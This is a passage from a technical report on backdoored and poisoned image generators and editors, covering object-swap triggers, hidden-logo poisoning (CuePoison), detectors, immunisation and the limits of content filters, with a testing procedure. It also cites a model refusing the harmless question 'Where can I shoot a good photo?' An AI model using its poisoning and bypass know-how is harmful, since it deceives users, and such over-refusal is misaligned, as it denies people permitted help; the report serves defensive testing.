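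The personalization attack misuses techniques for teaching a model a new object from a few pictures. The table leaves out Rickrolling, which Li, Xu and colleagues also class as an object swap. Rickrolling makes the text encoder treat a triggered prompt as a different prompt. It is easier to detect because its pictures were almost as similar to one another as VillanDiffusion's.

The paper's text gives false alarm rates below 5% for these swaps, but most of the rates in its results are between 10% and 20%. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 50 prompts per swap, roughly half of them triggered. With 25 triggered prompts, a measured rate of 52% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 72%.

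The low rate for motorbikes may come from the third step. BlackMirror has the language model treat synonyms as matches, and the target's name in the test was "bike", which can also mean a motorbike. A tester who knows which object swaps would matter could check for them separately. BlackMirror takes about 25 seconds per prompt on two consumer graphics cards, which is acceptable for an audit but slow for a public service.

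### Looking inside the model

The other detectors need access to the model's internal calculations. *T2IShield* (2024) uses the cross-attention maps, averaged over 50 denoising steps. In a normal prompt, "dog" and "beach" have different maps because they refer to different parts of the picture. A trigger can take over the attention of the other words and make all the maps look alike, which *T2IShield* calls the assimilation phenomenon.

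T2IShield's simpler test, FTT, measures how much the cross-attention maps for a prompt's words differ. Suppose a picture had two regions and the maps were (0.9, 0.1) for "dog" and (0.1, 0.9) for "beach". Each map would lie √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57 from their average, (0.5, 0.5). If a trigger changed the maps to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), that distance would fall to 0.07, low enough for FTT to flag. A second test, CDA, uses covariance matrices to compare the finer structure of the maps.

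The attention signal is weak for object swaps, probably because the other words keep their normal roles. In Li, Xu and colleagues' tests, T2IShield caught 31% of the prompts that triggered BadT2I's dog-to-cat swap but also flagged 27% of clean prompts. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a later method, DAA, which tracks how attention changes from step to step instead of averaging it.

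NaviT2I looks for a word in the prompt with an unusually large effect on the network. It masks the tokens one at a time and measures how much the neuron activations change in the early denoising steps. Masking a word like "dog" should change them a lot because it changes the prompt's meaning, so NaviT2I adjusts for the change in meaning. It flags a prompt when one token stands out far more than tokens do in clean prompts.

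Chen and colleagues, who developed SemBD, found that NaviT2I flagged 96% of prompts containing BadT2I's trigger, an invisible character, but only 22% of those containing EvilEdit's, an ordinary phrase. An invisible character has no meaning, so its effect should be easy to spot. NaviT2I also flagged 10% of prompts on a clean model.

### Disturbing the attention

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, present a detector called SET. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ and measures how the output of the cross-attention layers responds:

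R(λ) = softmax(λS)V

S holds the attention scores and V the values. If "dog" scores 2 and "beach" scores 0, λ = 0.2 changes their weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.60 and 0.40, and λ = 7 gives "dog" nearly all the weight.

SET uses five factors from 0.2 to 20 and records the changes over the first five denoising steps. A small network learns from 1,000 clean prompts to map these records to points near a common centre. SET flags a prompt if its point falls too far from that centre. The clean prompts run through the suspect model, so the tester doesn't need a clean model.

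Li, Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that clean and triggered prompts respond differently to scaling. For a scaling factor λ close to 1, the average squared change in the output is approximately Γ(λ − 1)², where Γ measures how sensitive a group of prompts is to scaling. However, the proof assumes that Γ differs between the two groups, and SET's factors are far from 1, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

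The main measure in those experiments is AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. SET averaged 95.1% over five attacks but only 83.4% on EvilEdit, the one attack whose test clearly involved an object swap. On EvilEdit, SET's accuracy at its own threshold was 65.1%, while one version of DAA reached 73.1%.

Even 83.4% may be too favourable. The triggered prompts all mentioned a cat, while the clean prompts were random captions, so SET may partly have been separating cats from other subjects. A fairer test would compare prompts containing "beautiful cat" with prompts containing "black cat".

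SET is also very sensitive to its settings. Using 1,200 clean prompts instead of 1,000 lowered the average AUROC from 95.1% to 44.5%, and using three denoising steps instead of five lowered it to 42.0%. A tester who doesn't know the attack can't tell which settings will work.

### Learning how denoising normally proceeds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, also train only on clean prompts. At each denoising step, their detector, NDDL, summarises the attention maps, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise in a list of numbers r. A small network learns to predict the next list from the current one. The error at step t is

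E = |r(t+1) − predicted r(t+1)|² / d

where d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over short windows, such as five steps, and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. It flags scores that are more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean for clean prompts.

NDDL was 98.5% accurate on EvilEdit for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. In a separate comparison on BadT2I, accuracy was 99% with all three signals combined but no higher than 64% with any one of them.

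NDDL is one of the few detectors with results for newer architectures. Its accuracy was 91.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 92.3% on PixArt-α, both of which use transformers. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 test used Rickrolling, an attack that puts a backdoor in the text encoder. The result shows that NDDL can detect that kind of backdoor, but not how well it detects a swap that leaves the rest of the scene intact.

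### Why published scores are hard to rely on

Four studies tested the same three older detectors on EvilEdit and got very different results:

| Detector | AUROC, Li, Li and colleagues | AUROC, Li, Liu and colleagues | Caught / false alarms, Li, Xu and colleagues | Caught / false alarms, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 36% (FTT), 45% (CDA) | 86% | 43% / 73% | 35% / 11% (FTT), 11% / 5% (CDA) |
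| NaviT2I | 71% | 95.5% | 62% / 18% | 22% / 10% |
| UFID | 49% | 62% | 67% / 38% | 37% / 19% |

The studies used different prompts and measures, and one used Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of 1.5, but these differences may not explain why T2IShield did worse than guessing in one study and reached 86% in another. NDDL's 98.5% comes from the study where T2IShield and NaviT2I had their highest scores, so NDDL might score lower under the other studies' conditions.

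### What an alarm means when triggers are rare

Researchers usually test detectors on a set of prompts in which half contain a trigger. In ordinary use, nearly all prompts are clean, so false alarms can greatly outnumber correct ones.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, and a detector catches 95% of triggered prompts but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 contain a trigger, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean prompts. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged prompts, or about one in 54, contain a trigger. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, 95% of the prompts it flags would contain one.

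At BlackMirror's rates for EvilEdit's cat-to-zebra swap, about one alarm in 120 would be real. A detector that catches 95% of triggers would have to flag no more than about 0.1% of clean prompts for half its alarms to be real. None of these studies shows a false-alarm rate that low across object swaps.

A second detector can help. If both have the rates in the example and make errors independently, about one in four of the alarms they both raise is real. Their errors probably aren't independent, since an unusual prompt could cause errors in both. In a one-time audit, a better way to check each alarm is to generate pictures with and without the suspicious words, using the same seeds.

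### Where detectors miss newer backdoors

SemBD's trigger is a described event, so there may be no single token for a detector to find. Chen and colleagues compared how often detectors flagged its triggered prompts with how often they flagged prompts on a clean model:

| Detector | SemBD, triggered prompts flagged | Clean model, prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| UFID | 20.1% | 18.7% |
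| T2IShield, FTT | 25.8% | 11.4% |
| T2IShield, CDA | 2.0% | 5.4% |

Only FTT flagged clearly more triggered prompts. When the target contained a single object instead of several, FTT flagged 100% of triggered prompts and CDA 98%, but NaviT2I and UFID still flagged only 34% and 16%.

Wang and colleagues tested the detectors T2IShield and DAA on Hydra's object swaps. On prompts from two caption datasets, no version of either detector had an F1 score above 32%. On ImageNet, the best version scored 66%.

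None of these studies tests BlackMirror, SET or NDDL on SemBD or Hydra. BlackMirror might do well on Hydra, because the wrong object is visible in the picture. But it could miss a swap whose trigger is an event, because removing a matching object from the prompt might also remove part of the trigger.

### Finding and removing the trigger

After flagging a prompt, NDDL can look for the words responsible. It replaces each token in turn with several words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "with", and calculates

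C = score of the original prompt − median score after replacement

A large C means that the prompt looks much more normal without that token. The table shows how often each method identified every token of the trigger on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Several tokens | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Look-alike character | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
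| Whole sentence | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

These tests used fixed triggers. A trigger with no fixed wording, such as SemBD's, would be harder to locate, because replacing any of several words could weaken it.

Once testers know the trigger, they can block it in prompts or fine-tune the model to remove the backdoor. Zhai and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove one of the BadT2I backdoors. Li, Li and colleagues describe methods that edit the weights so that the trigger no longer produces the target, but warn that such repairs can lower image quality.

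Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger is harder. Chen and colleagues tried pruning, which removes a share of the model's weights. SemBD still worked at least 97% of the time after they pruned 30% of the weights. Pruning 50% stopped it completely but made the model's ordinary pictures much worse, raising FID from 23.8 to 47.5.

A user can also leave the backdoor in place and try to keep prompts from triggering it. An earlier defence by Chew and colleagues alters characters and words in the prompt. According to *Dynamic Attention Analysis*, this prevents triggers from working but can't reliably identify which prompts contained one. *PEPPER* (2025) found that simply replacing words with synonyms left backdoors working, while long, detailed prompts weakened them. It therefore rewrites each prompt into a longer one that is further from the original in meaning but should produce a similar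 picture. The picture may then include details the user didn't request.

### A short test procedure

1. Check the publisher's account name and the file's checksum. If a clean parent model exists, list the weights that differ from it.
2. Choose the objects whose replacement would matter. Request each one in ordinary prompts with several seeds, and check separately whether the source and the likely targets are present. This can reveal a swap without a trigger, such as one planted by Nightshade.
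3. Add possible triggers to the same prompts: invisible characters, look-alike letters, common adjectives, and any unusual words that the supplier recommends. Compare the pictures with those from the unaltered prompts. If a clean parent exists, run the same prompts and seeds on it too.
4. Run BlackMirror and at least one detector that reads the model's internals. Set the thresholds on clean prompts about the same objects, and report the false-alarm rate.
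5. Plant a known, harmless swap in a separate copy of the model and run the same detectors on it. If they miss this swap, their silence about the original means little.
6. Follow up every alarm with and without the suspicious words. If the model will go into service, remove invisible characters, replace look-alike letters, and keep comparing requests with outputs.

If these steps find nothing, the tester can say that the chosen objects appeared correctly in the prompts tried, and that the detectors could find at least one kind of planted swap. If 3,000 randomly chosen user prompts produce no swaps, the tester can also estimate that fewer than about 0.1% of similar prompts would produce one. But the model could still draw the wrong object every time the trigger appears, so that limit doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the trigger and can put it in a prompt.

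## Testing image editors for replaced objects

An edited picture can show the wrong object because the user asked an editor to replace something in a real photograph and is passing off the result as genuine. An honest user can also get an object they didn't ask for, because someone else prepared the picture to cause this or tampered with the editor.

### When the user asks for the swap

People build image editors partly to replace objects, so someone forging a photo this way needs no adversarial technique. An editor that can replace a boiler in a photo without changing the rest of the kitchen would score well on *EdiVal-Agent*'s tests, and it would also make the most convincing forgeries. A tester can still measure how convincing the results are and which requests a service refuses.

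In September 2026, Donald Trump posted a picture on Truth Social of himself welcoming the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at a military air base. *Trump delte manipuleret billede* (Madsen, 2026) compares it with press photographs of the event, in which Trump grimaces as a bomber passes overhead. In the posted picture he stands straight and salutes, one of his gloves seems to be missing, and the aircraft, Xi's appearance and parts of the background look different. *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA* (Artuch, 2026), a fact-check for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, concludes that someone manipulated the picture with AI. The experts cited in ntv's *Trump soll Staatsbesuchs-Foto mit KI manipuliert haben* (2026) assume the same.

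The possible substitution is a woman standing behind Trump. Madsen identifies her as Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, and notes that her face and clothes look different in the posted picture. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene*, the figure appears to be Natalie Harp, a close aide to Trump, though the article treats this as speculation and mostly describes people who are missing, including both first ladies. Together, the two accounts suggest that an aide replaced an official, but neither outlet reports exactly that.

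Even if the woman is Harp, too much else in the scene changed for this to meet the third condition for an object substitution. The motive is also unclear. Madsen reports that nobody knows who made the changes, and the White House had not commented when The Jerusalem Post published its article. An editor that redraws a whole scene can alter a bystander's face without being instructed to, and the picture alone doesn't show whether someone asked for the change.

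A case in New Zealand earlier that month was almost certainly an accident. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026) relays a report by the broadcaster RNZ about a bass guitar that Auckland police had recovered. The police posted a photograph of it, describing it as a Fender worth $4,299. People who saw the post objected that the guitar in the photograph had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and one put its value at $600. The manager of the music store in the photograph told RNZ that the instrument really was a Fender. The police had told him they used AI because the bass looked "too blurry".

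If the maker's name was unreadable in the blurred original, the tool had to invent one. Changing a logo is a smaller edit than turning a dog into a cat, but here it made one product look like another. The logo also changed without an attacker, so anyone testing an attack that changes brands has to run the same edit on untouched pictures and count how often the brand changes anyway.

Many falsified photographs contain no replaced objects. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong after her arrest, altered to show her in tears (Fortune, 2026). A detector that only lists objects would find the same person in both the original and the altered picture.

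People could challenge all three pictures because they had something to compare them with: press photographs, the original of the arrest picture, or knowledge of what a Squier costs. A home buyer who sees one photograph of a boiler has nothing to compare it with.

### When someone has tampered with the editor or the picture

Editing models can also have backdoors like those described earlier. *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification* (Sun, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes one, *TrojanEdit* (2026), which makes an editor produce an output the attacker chose in advance. The trigger can be in the instruction or the picture.

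A trigger in the picture makes the attack easier to deliver, because the attacker can publish pictures that contain it and wait for users to edit them with the backdoored editor. Attacking a backdoored generator requires someone to get an odd word into the user's prompt. Cleaning up the text, for example by removing invisible characters, would not stop the attack on the editor. Testers can compare the editor's results with those of a clean copy, as they would for a generator, but this finds the backdoor only if one of the test pictures contains the trigger.

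The attacker can also alter only the input picture, without changing the editor. *FoolSDEdit* (2024) does this to SDEdit, an older method that turns a rough painting into a realistic picture by adding noise to it and letting a diffusion model remove the noise. If a roughly painted face could be a man or a woman, SDEdit draws each with some probability. The attack adjusts the painting's exposure and adds motion blur until SDEdit mostly draws faces with the attribute the attacker chose. The faint pixel noise that most adversarial attacks use worked much less well.

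FoolSDEdit changes an attribute of a face but does not replace the person with a different kind of object. It also relies on the painting being vague enough to match more than one output.

### A faint logo that an unaltered editor draws clearly

Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in two commercial editors. When they hid a faint logo in a picture and asked for something related to it, the editors often drew the logo clearly. They call this hidden cue amplification. In one example, a user asks the editor to "add a car", and it adds a Mercedes because the picture contains a Mercedes logo that the user can't see.

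To hide the cue, they shift the red, green and blue values of every pixel inside the logo's outline by a fixed amount, which they call the injection strength. The color values run from 0 to 255, so a strength of 2 changes each by less than 1% of the range.

The first experiments used a Mercedes logo at strength 2, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the editor. Sun and colleagues took 100 pairs of prompts from HQ-Edit, a public dataset. In each pair, one prompt describes a scene and the other is an instruction to add a car. They generated every scene twice with FLUX.1-dev, once from the original prompt and once from the same prompt plus a request for a solid background and an empty middle.

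When Sun and colleagues asked for a car on plain backgrounds, 45% of the edits showed the logo. When they asked for a laptop, only 3% did. They also tried a dragon, a tornado, a burger and a mountain, and success generally rose with the CLIP similarity between the request and the logo. The background mattered as much as the request, since only 1% of the car edits showed the logo on textured backgrounds.

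With 100 edits in each group, the true rate for the group at 45% could be about 35% to 55%, and the true rates for the groups at 3% and 1% are almost certainly below 10%. Chance therefore can't explain either gap. The low rates also suggest that Gemini rarely adds a Mercedes logo by itself. However, a car on an empty background may be larger, which would make any logo easier to see.

Sun and colleagues measured how busy a background was with Shannon entropy, which is low when a few colours fill most of the picture and high when many colours are equally common:

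H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the picture that has colour i. A picture with eight equally common colours has an entropy of 3 bits. Success dropped sharply above 3 bits, probably because a shift of two steps is hard to detect among larger differences in colour.

The cause is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how these editors process a picture. Sun and colleagues suggest that the editor treats the cue as part of what the user wants. This would fit the designs described earlier in which a vision-language model reads the picture and the instruction together.

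### The trade-off between hiding the cue and making it work

A second experiment used six cues. Three were the logos of Apple, Mercedes-Benz and McDonald's. The other three were shapes meant to favour one form of an object over another: an Eastern dragon with a snake-like body instead of a Western one, a spiral tornado instead of ordinary wind, and a flat-topped peak like Mount Fuji instead of an ordinary snowy mountain. A language model selected editing requests related to each cue from the InstructPix2Pix dataset.

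Thirty volunteers looked at the pictures before they were edited and reported whether they could see the cue. At strength 5, between 70% and 88% of the cues went unnoticed, depending on the pattern. At strength 10, only 30% to 67% went unnoticed. An ordinary user who isn't looking for a pattern would probably notice fewer cues.

Stronger cues generally worked better, so an attacker has to balance a cue's effectiveness against the chance that someone notices it. Suppose that raising the strength lifted the success rate from 50% to 70% but cut the share of unnoticed cues from 80% to 50%. If success and going unnoticed were independent, the share of pictures in which the cue is both effective and unnoticed would fall from 40% to 35%.

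Sun and colleagues also edited the pictures without a cue, which matters because an editor asked for a storm may well draw a tornado anyway. The table gives the share of edits that showed the target. Each figure is the average of the volunteers' and GPT-5.1's judgments, and the rates with a cue include cases in which volunteers had noticed the cue.

| Editor | Without a cue | With a cue | Increase |
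|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.9% | 65.4% | 52.5 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.8% | 34.4% | 26.6 points |

Sun and colleagues also report Gemini results for only the strength-5 cues that volunteers had not noticed. The increase was still 46.7 percentage points on average, but it ranged from 25.6 to 93.3 points across the six patterns, and smaller patterns generally did worse. The average is therefore a weak predictor of how well another pattern would work.

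### Planting the cue through a generator

In those experiments the attacker alters every picture directly. In CuePoison, the second part of the study, the attacker instead poisons an image generator, which plants the cue in the victim's picture. The victim downloads the generator, makes a picture with an ordinary prompt, and later uploads the picture to an editor run by another company. In one example, the victim asks for a plate of sushi and gets a picture with an almost invisible McDonald's logo. When the victim asks the editor to change the setting to a sushi restaurant, the logo appears clearly in the result.

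A generator doesn't easily learn to draw a cue this faint, because the cue makes up so little of the picture that the model can leave it out and still have a low training error. Sun and colleagues therefore train in stages. They start with cues at strength 32, so that the model learns the shape, and work down through 16, 8 and 4 to 2. They keep some stronger examples in the later stages so that the model can still draw the shape.

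They also give more weight to the patches of the picture that contain the cue:

L = Σ wᵢ · |predictionᵢ − correct valueᵢ|² / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 + λ for patches inside the cue and 1 elsewhere

If the cue covered 100 of 4,000 patches, it would normally account for 2.5% of the total weight. With λ = 9, it would account for 1,000 of 4,900, or about 20%. Sun and colleagues increase λ as the cue gets fainter.

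Further terms compare the decoded picture with a clean version, pixel by pixel. The difference should equal the chosen strength inside the cue's outline and zero just outside it. Without the second requirement, the model could reduce its error by tinting the whole area without drawing the logo.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of FLUX.1-dev for each of the six cues, using low-rank adapters. On average, 84.17% of the generated pictures contained the cue. They also tried Silent Branding, an earlier method for making a generator add logos. It produced only Apple and McDonald's logos, and only rarely, and the volunteers always noticed them.

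The next table covers only the pictures in which the generator had successfully planted a cue:

| Outcome after editing | Judge | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target appears | Average of volunteers and GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 53.2% |
| Target appears, and nobody noticed the cue beforehand | Volunteers | 39.9% | 19.7% |
| Target appears, and nobody noticed the cue beforehand | GPT-5.1 | 47.3% | 42.5% |

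For the GPT editor, GPT-5.1's and the volunteers' results differ by more than 20 points on the outcome that matters most to an attacker. GPT-5.1 was judging its own edits, so the gap may be another case of a judge sharing weaknesses with the model it tests. The volunteers' figure of 19.7% is safer to use.

The study's main result is an end-to-end success rate of 48.13%, the share of generated pictures that show the target after editing. This rate appears to include pictures in which the editor would have drawn the target even without the planted cue, because multiplying the two editors' average success rate of about 57.3% by the 84.17% injection rate gives 48.3%, almost exactly the reported rate. By the volunteers' judgments, a planted cue raised the success rate by 39.9 points over unaltered pictures. Multiplying that increase by 84.17% suggests the attack changed the result for about 34%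 of generated pictures.

Both figures apply only to editing requests related to the cue, and the attacker can't control what the user asks for. If one request in 50 were related, an effect of 34% would change fewer than 1% of all edits. That could still be worthwhile for someone promoting a brand through a popular model, but it would be a poor way to deceive one particular person.

### How close this comes to substitution

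When a user asks for a car without naming a make, the request contains no source object for the attack to remove, so the first condition for a substitution hardly applies. The editor has to choose a make, and the cue influences that choice. The second condition is met whenever the logo appears. Sun and colleagues don't score the third, since they report whether the target appeared but not whether the edit preserved the rest of the picture.

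The dragon cue comes closer to object substitution. If it makes an editor draw an Eastern dragon instead of its usual Western one, one recognisable thing has replaced another. But the picture still matches the instruction, because the user asked for a dragon. BlackMirror compares the objects requested with the objects drawn, so it might detect an unrequested logo but could miss the change of dragon.

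To test for a true substitution, the instruction has to name something that conflicts with the cue. The following edits, made with the same scenes and the same number of attempts, would separate the possible effects:

| Picture | Instruction | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | "Add a car" | How often the editor chooses a Mercedes anyway |
| Mercedes cue | "Add a car" | Whether the cue decides a detail the user left open |
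| Clean | "Add a BMW" | How often the editor follows a named request |
| Mercedes cue | "Add a BMW" | Whether the cue overrides a named request |
| Mercedes cue | "Add a laptop" | Whether the cue appears in unrelated edits |

Only the fourth row tests substitution. Success requires a Mercedes in the picture, no BMW, and an otherwise unchanged scene. The same design works for whole objects, for example with a faint outline of a cat and a request for a dog.

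None of the studies described here shows an invisible disturbance reliably replacing a named object in a commercial editor. Sun and colleagues come closest, but they chose requests that left the brand or form open. They note that earlier attacks, which use the picture to override the user's request, add highly visible content. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models than the two Sun and colleagues tested, and the newer ones may respond differently.

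A small test could miss a real effect. If a brand appeared in 10% of edits without a cue and 30% with one, the difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors with 20 edits of each kind, which could be chance. With 100 of each, it would be about 3.7 standard errors.

### The same mechanism used as protection

Owners of photographs can use hidden disturbances too. Immunisation adds a faint one to a picture before publication, so that editors fail to change the picture as asked. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, state the aim as a maximisation problem:

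maximise L(G(x + δ, c), G(x, c)), with no entry of δ larger than 8/255

Here x is the photograph, δ the disturbance, c the editing instruction and G the editor. L measures the difference between the edits of the protected and original photographs. The limit means no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

To put a cat in the result, an attacker could keep the same limit but choose δ so that the edited image is as close as possible to a picture with a cat. As with prompt attacks, producing a chosen object is harder than spoiling the result.

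Some protective methods do aim at a target. *Universal image immunization against diffusion-based image editing via semantic injection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a single perturbation, meant to work on many images, that injects a different meaning so the editor responds to it instead of the real content. This is close to object substitution, except that the image's owner carries it out and doesn't need the result to look convincing.

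Most methods are designed only to spoil the edit, and much of the research concerns how to do so with less computation. An editor removes noise over many steps, and computing how each pixel affects the final result requires tracing the calculation back through all of them. PhotoGuard (2023), an early method, has one version that does this and another that uses less computation and targets only the encoder, which compresses the picture. According to Gu and colleagues, later denoising steps can weaken the effect of a disturbance aimed at an early part of the model.

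SPIN stops after an early step and estimates the finished picture in one jump. In Stable Diffusion 3, a noisy latent is a mixture of the clean latent z₀ and noise ε:

zₜ = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε

The network predicts v = ε − z₀, so subtracting t·v from zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε recovers z₀. For a single number with z₀ = 2, ε = 10 and t = 0.75, zₜ is 0.5 + 7.5 = 8, v is 8, and 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2. The network can't predict v exactly at such an early step, so the subtraction gives something like an average of the pictures that could still result.

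The owner also can't know what a stranger will ask the editor to do, and a disturbance tuned to one instruction may fail on others. SPIN therefore adds different random noise to the early state to make several versions of it, jumps to an estimate from each, and adjusts the disturbance to increase their average distance from the normal edit:

J = (1/K) · Σ [1 − cos(estimateₖ, normal edit)]

K is the number of versions. The method makes 20 adjustments of at most 1/255 each.

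Gu and colleagues protected 500 pictures and tried six instructions on each: the one used to make the disturbance and five others. They used two editors, InstructPix2Pix and a version of Stable Diffusion 3. Two vision-language models judged the edits, and the protection counted as successful if an edit failed to follow the instruction or badly damaged the picture. The success rates on the two editors were 90% and 94% with the original instruction and only slightly lower, at 85% and 91%, with the others.

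These rates don't measure whether a disturbance can produce a chosen object, because a smeared picture counts as a success. They also need to be compared with a control, since editors fail on unprotected pictures too. In Grebe and colleagues' test of FIBO-Edit, described earlier, the automatic judge rejected 33% of edits to unprotected pictures. If an editor fails that often without protection, a protection rate of 90% means the disturbance spoiled about 57 more edits per 100.

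SPIN also needs the editor's weights, so an owner can't run it on a closed editor. They would have to hope that a perturbation made for an open model also works on the closed one.

### What happens when someone resizes or compresses the picture

Pictures rarely reach an editor as their owner saved them, because websites shrink and compress them and people take screenshots. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and a disturbance designed to be invisible consists largely of such detail. Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein reported in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) that the protections they tested did not withstand JPEG compression.

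Later methods try to fix this. DCT-Shield (2025), which Gu and colleagues mention, adjusts the picture's frequencies instead of its individual pixels, partly to resist JPEG compression. JPEG also works on frequencies, so the method can put its changes where compression is less likely to remove them.

Hidden logos weaken as well, although a logo is one connected shape and should survive resizing better than fine noise. Sun and colleagues resized their pictures, took screenshots of them, or passed them through the encoder and decoder of another image model. For cues added directly to the picture, this processing reduced the average increase measured from the volunteers' judgments with Gemini from 49.2 points to 17.2. CuePoison's cues also still worked afterwards, with success rates that varied by type of processing.

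The same loss matters more for protection than for attack. An attacker who spreads thousands of pictures with a hidden logo can accept that most will fail, but the owner of one photograph needs the disturbance to survive in every copy that someone might edit. The owner also has to choose the disturbance before publishing the photograph, and anyone who wants to edit it can wait for a newer editor that the disturbance wasn't designed to affect.

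Testers should run every test on both the original files and copies that have been resized and compressed in the same way as real uploads. If an attack works only on the original files, it is a smaller threat than its published success rate suggests. A protection with the same limitation may not work once the picture is online.

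## What content filters can and cannot catch

A service can check every prompt and every picture for forbidden content and still return a cat to someone who asked for a dog, because neither animal is forbidden.

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, separates adversarial attacks, which are meant to produce a wrong output, from jailbreaks, which are meant to produce an output that breaks safety rules. Content filters defend against jailbreaks. Object substitution is an adversarial attack, and it is also a jailbreak only if the target object is forbidden.

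### What each filter examines

| Filter | What it examines | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The text of the prompt | A listed word or phrase |
| Prompt classifier | The prompt's wording or embedding | A meaning close to a forbidden category |
| Input check in an editor | The uploaded picture, sometimes with the instruction | Forbidden content, or a harmful combination of the two |
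| Image classifier | The finished picture | Forbidden content |

Word lists are the simplest content filters. Microsoft's *Default content safety policies* for its Azure OpenAI service include blocklists alongside classifiers. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* include an error message that advises customers to rephrase prompts containing "sensitive words". A word list matches words regardless of their meaning, so it can block harmless requests. Language models sometimes make the same mistake. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model refusing to answer "Where can I shoot a good photo?"

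A classifier on the prompt's embedding responds to the prompt's meaning rather than its spelling. *AEIOU* (2024) adds such a classifier to Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and the model generates no image when the classifier flags the prompt. In a test with 100 explicit requests, an automated attack that often succeeded against the unprotected model produced no forbidden images against the protected one.

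Filters often cover fewer categories of content in finished pictures than in prompts. Google Cloud lists 13 categories for its Gemini image models, including violence, hate, sexual content and realistic pictures of celebrities. Four of them, including "dangerous content", apply only to the prompt. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free classifier that developers can add to their products. It covers violence, sexual content and self-harm in pictures, but harassment, hate and illicit acts only in text.

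Commercial editors also check the uploaded picture before changing anything. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in the editors of OpenAI, Google and xAI. If the check flags the picture, the editor refuses every instruction, however harmless. Nasery and colleagues used this to immunise ordinary pictures against editing, making faint changes so that the checks would flag them. The editors refused to edit more than 88% of these pictures. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a picture contains anything forbidden.

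OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how a current service combines these checks:

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before the image model receives it.
2. A second model, which handles both text and pictures, checks the prompt and any uploaded picture.
3. The system also analyses the picture and the instruction together, to find malicious edits.
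4. The second model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

### Why a permitted swap passes

Content filters have little to flag when a suffix added to "a dog on a beach" makes the model draw a cat. The prompt contains no blocked words. The suffix moves the prompt's embedding towards cats, which are not close to any forbidden category, and the picture shows only a cat and a beach. Filters on an editing model have just as little to flag when a user uploads a photograph of a dog and asks for a cat.

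All of these filters test whether something belongs to a forbidden category. To catch the swap, a filter would have to test whether the picture shows what the user asked for or, for an edited photograph, what was really there.

Published safety scores don't measure this either. OpenAI tested its system, using the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Of these prompts, 77.0% led to a safe picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. But a cat drawn in response to a request for a dog would count as safe, so the 1.09% doesn't show how often objects change.

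Filters can also distort the measured success rate of a substitution attack. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, a blocked request can return an error that shows whether the input or the output was blocked and gives a category such as violence. Testers should count these blocks separately from failed attacks. If 30 of 100 attempts are blocked and 35 produce the target, the attack succeeded in 35% of all attempts but in 50% of the 70 that returned a picture.

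### When the target is forbidden everywhere

Content filters do check for targets such as graphic gore, but *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) notes that researchers have defeated them in published tests.

Which filters can catch a swapped object depends on where the attack makes the swap. A suffix changes the prompt and its embedding, so a word list, an embedding classifier or a check on the finished image might catch it. EvilEdit changes weights that come after the text encoder, so the word list and the embedding classifier both receive an ordinary prompt. Only a check on the finished image can stop this attack, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home may not have one.

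Filters also work better for some categories than others. Among the prompts that did not lead to a safe picture, OpenAI's system blocked 95% overall, but the rate was 99% in the sexual category and only 78% for prompts about wrongdoing. Some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures, so these percentages may overstate how many harmful pictures the filters prevented.

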